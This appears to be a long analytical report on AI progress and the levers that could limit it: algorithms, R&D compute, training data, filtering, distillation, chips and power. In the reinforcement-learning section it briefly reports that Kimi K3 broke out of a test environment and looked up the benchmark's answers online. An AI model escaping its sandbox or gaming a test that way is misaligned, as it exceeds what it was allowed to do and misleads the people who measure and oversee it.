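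Anthropic's data also support the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but the change is less distinct, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

None of this evidence separates the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, but OpenAI has not published one. The chart also doesn't show how much AI systems helped with the research. The backlog account can explain the progress without their help, but doesn't rule it out.

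### Progress that loss does not register

Techkoll reports that METR found no acceleration in February 2026 in its capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. If loss were a complete measure of ability, benchmark scores should have started rising faster then too. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Much of the gain in these scores came from training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Ivanov, the ECI frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress. In data that Epoch AI analysed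 in April 2026, the ECI's growth sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing.

Three METR researchers offered an explanation for the mismatch on 5 December 2026, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they write while reasoning. Models can use many tokens on both capability indices, so a model can gain points by using them better even if its loss barely changes. The balance between these two sources of progress has shifted at OpenAI. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of tokens and those of 2026 more from pretraining, the combined score could have kept rising steadily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing the models under the same output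 token limit.

Ivanov measured how much open models improve without any change in loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, about twice as fast. Ivanov doesn't know whether the ratio is similar for closed models, or whether it would hold if a limit on loss, such as the one Pachocki has proposed, forced developers to rely on post-training.

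The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls faster than studies of pretraining suggest, because developers also improve models after pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three co-authors surveyed techniques for doing this. They estimated that most of the techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model in these ways usually cost less than 1% of what its original training did. The gains apply to particular tasks and overlap with one another, so they can't simply be multiplied by the threefold annual gain in pretraining efficiency.

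### The compute behind new algorithms

A limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress if researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each innovation, Barnett took the experiments in the paper that introduced it and added up their operations and the combined speed of the chips they ran on.

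Some of the most important ideas took very little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 running at a third of its peak speed could do the same in about a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible compute. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check the results without training whole models. Developing such methods can still require many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips, took hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

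Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a compute cap would have blocked. Capping operations at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

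But compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. Both grew faster than the computation a dollar could buy. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use significant compute will need 10^24 FLOP. Caps at those levels, which are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, might slow progress noticeably.

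Barnett's totals omit failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work and most of the later tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. They also omit everything that closed companies kept secret and all innovations in post-training. The experiments a paper reports may account for a small part of the compute a company used to find an innovation. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending are consistent with this, since most of its R&D compute went to research and experiments. But researchers who had plenty of chips had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they might run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

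Small experiments are less informative than the catalogue implies, because some gains depend on scale. A researcher limited to 10^20 FLOP would measure a 10% improvement from Davidson's hypothetical mixture-of-experts design and might drop it for something that looked better. The cap would then have hidden the value of a design the researcher had already discovered. This did not happen with the Transformer, which beat its rivals in its first small experiments, and nobody has estimated how often it would happen.

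### What sped up research at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic offers more recent evidence on what drives algorithmic progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. METR's main published measurement is that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

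The 1.9-fold estimate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the speed-up was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's caution that overfitting to benchmarks might have raised the estimate. METR also cautioned that AECI may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work.

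METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of it to AI. In informal polls, some staff estimated that AI sped them up as much as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up the research. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because of the same one-off benefit. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. But its 80% estimate is about the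 acceleration still under way in October 2026, which a single change in training methods explains less easily.

If AI did cause most of the speed-up, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall capability depends on effective compute, which grows through bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the runs keep growing at the old pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

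New algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so this factor has to keep growing. Cotra's tentative estimate for late 2026 is about 10.

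Tadepalli rejects the assumption that R&D compute stayed on its old path. In Greenblatt's formula, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, another chip is worth more when researchers have more ideas to test. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and chip prices don't change, it makes financial sense for the company to buy K times as much R&D compute too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress therefore takes twice as much labour, compared with 3.5 times as much if compute stays fixed.

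When both inputs grow by the same factor, each input's share of the credit is proportional to its exponent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarises the result as 44% of the acceleration from AI (55% of METR's 80%) and 36% from additional R&D compute. The remaining 20% is the part METR did not attribute to AI. METR excluded training compute, but that doesn't answer the argument, because the chips in question ran experiments. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher described people as limited by ideas and compute and "no longer bottlenecked on code".

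A company that is short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers, and each further transfer costs it more than the last. In Tadepalli's model, AI's share reaches 80% only if this marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic reallocated its chips so slowly that it had made less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible because Anthropic watches its compute so closely.

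The effect of limiting R&D compute depends on which account is right. If additional R&D compute supplied more than a third of the acceleration, limiting it would slow research directly. It would also prevent a developer from getting the full benefit of more productive researchers, who would not have enough chips to test all their ideas. If AI labour supplied almost all of the acceleration while experimental compute stayed roughly the same, the limit would achieve less, unless it also reduced the compute available to run the AI researchers.

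The exponents rest on little evidence. Cotra uses equal weights as a simplification, and a split of 90% labour and 10% compute would bring Tadepalli's result close to METR's. Spending data offer a rough check, because under the formula a company that spends efficiently divides its money between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference. Even if the whole $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, labour's share would be only 41%. The test is crude, because the compute figure includes final training runs as well as experiments, but it doesn't support the 90% split.

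Small changes in the exponents make a large difference to predictions about a cap:

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Labour increase needed to double algorithmic progress, with compute fixed | Pace after losing nine-tenths of R&D compute, with labour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2-fold | 79% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5-fold | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4-fold | 32% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 10-fold | 20% |

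Cutting a developer's R&D compute by 90% could thus slow its algorithmic progress by about 20% or by 80%. The effect could be even greater if labour cannot always make up for missing chips. No developer has published the data that would narrow the range, such as quarterly changes in its R&D compute and its rate of algorithmic progress.

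## Training data: how much exists and whether it can be restricted

Developers that follow the scaling laws need more text to train bigger models, and people have written only a limited amount. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public human-written text exists and when a single training run would need all of it. Their 2024 revision put that date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

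### Estimating the stock

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate on the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's median estimate is higher, at 510 trillion, because they simulated the whole range of each input and the index could be several times larger than 250 billion pages.

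Much of this text is useless for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best when trained on the top 10% of a web sample, and adding the rest did not help. Other developers had kept more and still got good results, so the team assumed that 10–40% of the text was usable.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though each repeat teaches the model less. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could at most match the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much text. The team lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of repeats.

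| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to use | About 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repetition | About fourfold | 3 to 5 |
| Effective stock | About 400 trillion tokens | – |

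The central values for quality and repetition are the midpoints of the team's ranges. With these values, a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, is good text, and repeating it makes it equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the team's final figure.

To forecast demand, the team averaged two projections. One continued the historical trend of training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year. The other calculated dataset sizes from forecasts of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The largest datasets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and at 2.4-fold a year they would reach 400 trillion in just over four years. Training a model on that much text at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, they would run out of text about a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

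The range of dates is fairly narrow, even though the size of the stock is so uncertain, because demand grows so quickly. Doubling the stock delays the date by only about ten months, so the 16-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates of the raw stock shifts it by little more than three years.

### The forecast in late 2026

The early end of the range has arrived, and there is no sign that developers have used all the available text. At 2.4-fold growth, the largest datasets should have reached about 60 trillion tokens during 2026, but the published figures are much lower. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier. Leading American companies don't publish their figures, but Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series was 27 trillion. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell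 faster in 2026 than before, which would be surprising if the company were short of text.

A forecast with a median of 2028 could still be right. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At his ratio of 60 tokens per active parameter, it would need about 120 trillion tokens, slightly more than all the good text in the central estimate, so Anthropic would have to repeat some text or find other sources. If compute kept growing fivefold a year after that, developers would need 400 trillion tokens at the same ratio in about a year and a half, around the middle of 2028.

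### Where more data comes from

Models can generate enough text to train on, but its quality is harder to ensure. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report from early 2024 that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or three times the amount of text used to train Kimi K2. When researchers repeatedly trained models on model-written text, the output became more uniform and less realistic, and in some experiments performance fell. Mixing in human text reduced the problem.

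Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Checking adds new information by showing which of a model's attempts were right. An unchecked essay written by a model mostly repeats what the model learned from people, along with the model's own mistakes. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether synthetic data would be as useful in subjects where answers are hard to verify.

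Reinforcement learning (RL) applies the same idea to whole tasks. An RL environment is a program that sets a task, lets the model act and scores the result. For example, it might give the model broken software and test the repair. The model's attempts become its training data, so the developer needs good environments and enough compute to run them, but no new human text.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including RL across hundreds of kinds of work. It scored 61% on the company's test of long programming tasks, up from 56% for Kimi K3. On another in-house test, the share of factual claims that were false fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave no details of its training data or compute, so RL may not account for all of these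 gains.

Somebody has to build these environments and make sure a high score requires doing the task. In August 2026 Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment and found the benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If a training environment had the same flaw, RL would reward the model for cheating. Environments are also harder to build for work whose results take months to appear or depend on people's judgement, and more chips don't speed up physical experiments.

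Users provide a third source of data. Their questions, corrections and complaints show developers what people want and where models fail, but there is little public evidence of how much training on them improves models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the private text on other companies' services, and put social media and messaging apps at around a quadrillion (10^15) tokens each. They calculated that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, much of the text is poor, and competing companies hold different parts of it.

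Developers can use compute to generate training data, through synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Those with many chips can therefore get around a shortage of text, at least for work that computers can check. Developers with fewer chips have to rely more on what people have already written, so a general limit on access to text would harm them most.

### Copyright

Copyright is the main law that already restricts training text, but it is meant to protect authors. It can protect a novel and a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals equally, and it doesn't protect the facts in the paper. Copyright can still be expensive for developers. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims. The settlement equals about two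 weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also remove particular subjects from the training data so that a model never learns them. Moonshot tried this with hacking, after finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro had become steadily better at attacking software as training continued. The company discovered this before it released the model's weights for anyone to download. According to Maier, nobody had intended to teach the model this. The ability came from security material in the general data and from security tasks among the RL environments. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

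The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. The older Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3.

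Two things probably explain why the effect was so small. First, Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. Second, attacking software uses the same skills as repairing it. A programmer who can find and understand an obscure bug has done much of the work of exploiting it, so a developer probably couldn't remove the rest of the model's ability to attack software without making it worse at programming.

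ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By its own figures, Moonshot succeeded even among open models. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open, scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. But attackers could download DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts denied them very little.

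### Filtering biology from the start

A controlled study of biological knowledge had much better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed in whether the team had filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data.

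The filter had two stages. The first searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier separated worrying documents from harmless biology among the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute that went into training the model. The team also tried a less selective version without the classifier, which removed every document the word list had flagged, or about 8% of the pretraining text.

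The team measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably also has related knowledge that is dangerous. Some could be answered without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a separate test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

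Most safeguards on open models fail after a little more training, and earlier ones usually broke within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers they had removed, and the models still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. This attack took about 17 hours on two chips. It used roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for the original training, so the study doesn't show how the models would hold up against an attacker with more compute.

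The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered questions well when the team put the abstract of the relevant paper before the question. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper may not gain much from having a model read it. This is less reassuring for stronger models, which can combine many papers and plan the laboratory work.

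The biology test measures knowledge of facts, many of which appear only in specialised papers that the team removed from the data before training, whereas Moonshot's test requires a skill that a model can build from ordinary programming. Moonshot's model is also about 400 times larger, and a model that size may be able to work out some missing knowledge from the remaining data. Filtering therefore looks most promising for rare facts that are hard to deduce, though nobody has published a similar experiment on a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data but didn't say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

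### Distillation

A model can still learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because they show the weaker model how to reach a result. The weaker model's developer doesn't need the documents that the stronger one learned from, and could use any unfiltered model that answers questions about the subject.

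Distillation also lets a developer benefit from a competitor's compute. On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hid their customers' identities, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

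The advisory gives little evidence that outsiders can check. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they don't say so.

China's government rejected the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and said China would retaliate against any measures taken on this pretext. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately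 respond to a request for comment.

The ministry is right that American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while the agencies accuse companies of evading access restrictions and breaking terms of use. Neither of Beijing's replies addresses that part of the accusation.

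The evidence that the Chinese companies distilled American models is stronger than the evidence of how much they gained from it. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The amounts of data suggest that distillation can't replace pretraining, since ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Distilled data matters mainly in the later stages of training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change what a model can do, as DeepSeek showed with its own small models. A company still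 needs the chips to train a large base model first.

Distillation also copies only what the stronger model outputs. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at attacking software. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in to a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse to write attacks, which leaves little to copy. If so, refusals protect against distillation as well as direct misuse, but only until the other developer trains its model in the skill by other means. Moonshot's uncut version of K3.1 Pro suggests that this can happen within a few months.

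Distillation is also hard to stop because it needs so little data. At the rate reported in early 2024, OpenAI's models generated ten billion tokens in about two hours, so a campaign spread over thousands of accounts and several months would be a tiny part of a large company's traffic. The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

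## Chips and electricity as physical limits

Developers can copy data or generate more of it, but someone has to manufacture every chip and supply it with electricity. Outsiders have a good deal of evidence about both chips and electricity, because chipmakers report their revenue and a large data centre needs permits, a power supply and buildings that are visible in satellite images.

### Counting the world's chips

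Chipmakers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates the numbers for the largest designers. For Nvidia, the biggest, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

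In the year to January 2025, for example, that revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at an average price of $28,200 per chip, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million Hopper chips. The estimate would be 3.3 million at $25,000 each and 2.6 million at $32,000.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, imply that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 8% too high and 15% too low. Huang put the Blackwell total at 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

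Other companies are harder to track. Google buys its TPU chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. It estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the parts. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates. It is least sure about Amazon, which has disclosed little. Most of the database's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the middle estimate to about 1.5 times it.

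In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total AI chip sales up to the end of 2025 were about 20 million H100-equivalents. If that estimate is off by a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be as low as 13 million or as high as 30 million. The total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year.

The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the rate held through 2026, chipmakers sold around 33 million H100-equivalents during the year and the cumulative total is now above 50 million. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales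 of its new Rubin chips by July.

The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and real performance also depends on things like memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

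### What holds up production

An AI chip has three main parts that few companies can make. The logic, which does the arithmetic, needs the most advanced fabrication. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two with connections too dense for ordinary methods. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply went to the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

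| Component | Main manufacturers | Share used by the four designers | When supply was tightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | From 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 12% | Likely to tighten in the next few years |

TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by building more capacity. Analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI suggest that its capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later. The analysts expected about 100,000 a month by the end of 2026.

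Memory then became the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out, with customers offering to pay for new production lines. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200 of 2024. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

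Logic chips have been easier to get because the same factories also make chips for phones and computers, and AI companies can outbid the buyers of those chips. This won't work indefinitely, because Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of the most advanced capacity.

These shortages already force developers to make choices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

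### How much power a training run takes

The power a training run draws is:

power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

An H100 chip is rated to draw at most 700 watts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, or 1.4 kilowatts for each H100. The extra power covers everything else on the site, such as ordinary processors, networking, cooling and power conversion losses.

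Cooling is probably not the largest part of this overhead at modern sites. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in efficient data centres run by the big cloud companies and over 30% in less efficient corporate ones. Much of the rest of the overhead is therefore in the servers themselves.

Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series was 25,000 H100s. They would draw:

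25,000 × 0.7 kW × 2 = 35,000 kW, or 35 megawatts (MW)

Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the chips would use about 76 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the low end of American prices since 2000, the electricity would cost about $11 million. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $108 million, and the rent normally includes electricity. Even a large tax on electricity would therefore add little to the cost of training.

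The largest sites are far bigger than this run would need. A campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The run would use 3% of that power. If Anthropic used every chip there at the same efficiency, it could finish the run in just over three days. Running the whole campus for 90 days would give about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the estimate for Grok 4.

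A given amount of training also doesn't require a particular amount of power. A developer with 8,600 H100s could do the same run in a little under nine months while drawing only 12 MW. The run would use about the same amount of energy, but the site would be much less noticeable to anyone monitoring the grid.

Each watt also supports more computation every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven months. That is 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computation per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% annually. A limit fixed in megawatts would allow more training every year unless the authorities kept lowering it.

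### How long a run can sensibly last

A developer short of chips can't make up for the shortage by training indefinitely, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, and a competitor that starts later with better ones may finish first.

The best length follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length T has to start T earlier, when each dollar bought less effective compute by a factor of e^(−gT). The total is proportional to:

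T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Then *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 of that growth. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster than before.

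The calculation assumes that a developer keeps using the methods it started with. In practice, it can add new chips partway through, or continue training an existing model with better methods, as Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now do. The best length for a training run also depends on how fast the field is moving. It would fall to 5.7 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, but rise to about 17 months if regulation froze hardware and slowed algorithmic improvement to twofold a year. Developers could then offset part of the restriction by training for longer.

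### Forecasts of electricity use

In April 2025, the IEA forecast in *Energy demand from AI* that the world's data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. It barely changed the forecast a year later in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report for the Department of Energy covers the United States. Epoch AI looked only at AI, in a 2025 forecast with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, and in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

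| Forecast | What it covers | Starting point | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | All data centres, United States | 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 | 6.7% to 12% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | AI, United States | About 5 GW | More than 50 GW in 2030 |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | AI data centres, United States | – | Up to 100 GW in 2030 |

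Gigawatts measure the power a site can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours measure the energy it uses over time. A site drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, so 100 GW of AI data centres running constantly at full power would use 876 TWh. In 2025 the IEA projected that all American data centres, including those not used for AI, would use only about 425 TWh in 2030.

Part of the gap arises because data centres seldom use their full capacity. The methods also differ. The IEA forecasts how much power developers will get, starting with the number of servers that the industry expects to ship and allowing for shortages and slow grid connections. Ostrovsky estimates how much power developers would want if the amount that AI data centres require kept roughly doubling each year, as it has so far. This gives the 100 GW figure, and Ostrovsky asks afterwards whether supply could keep up.

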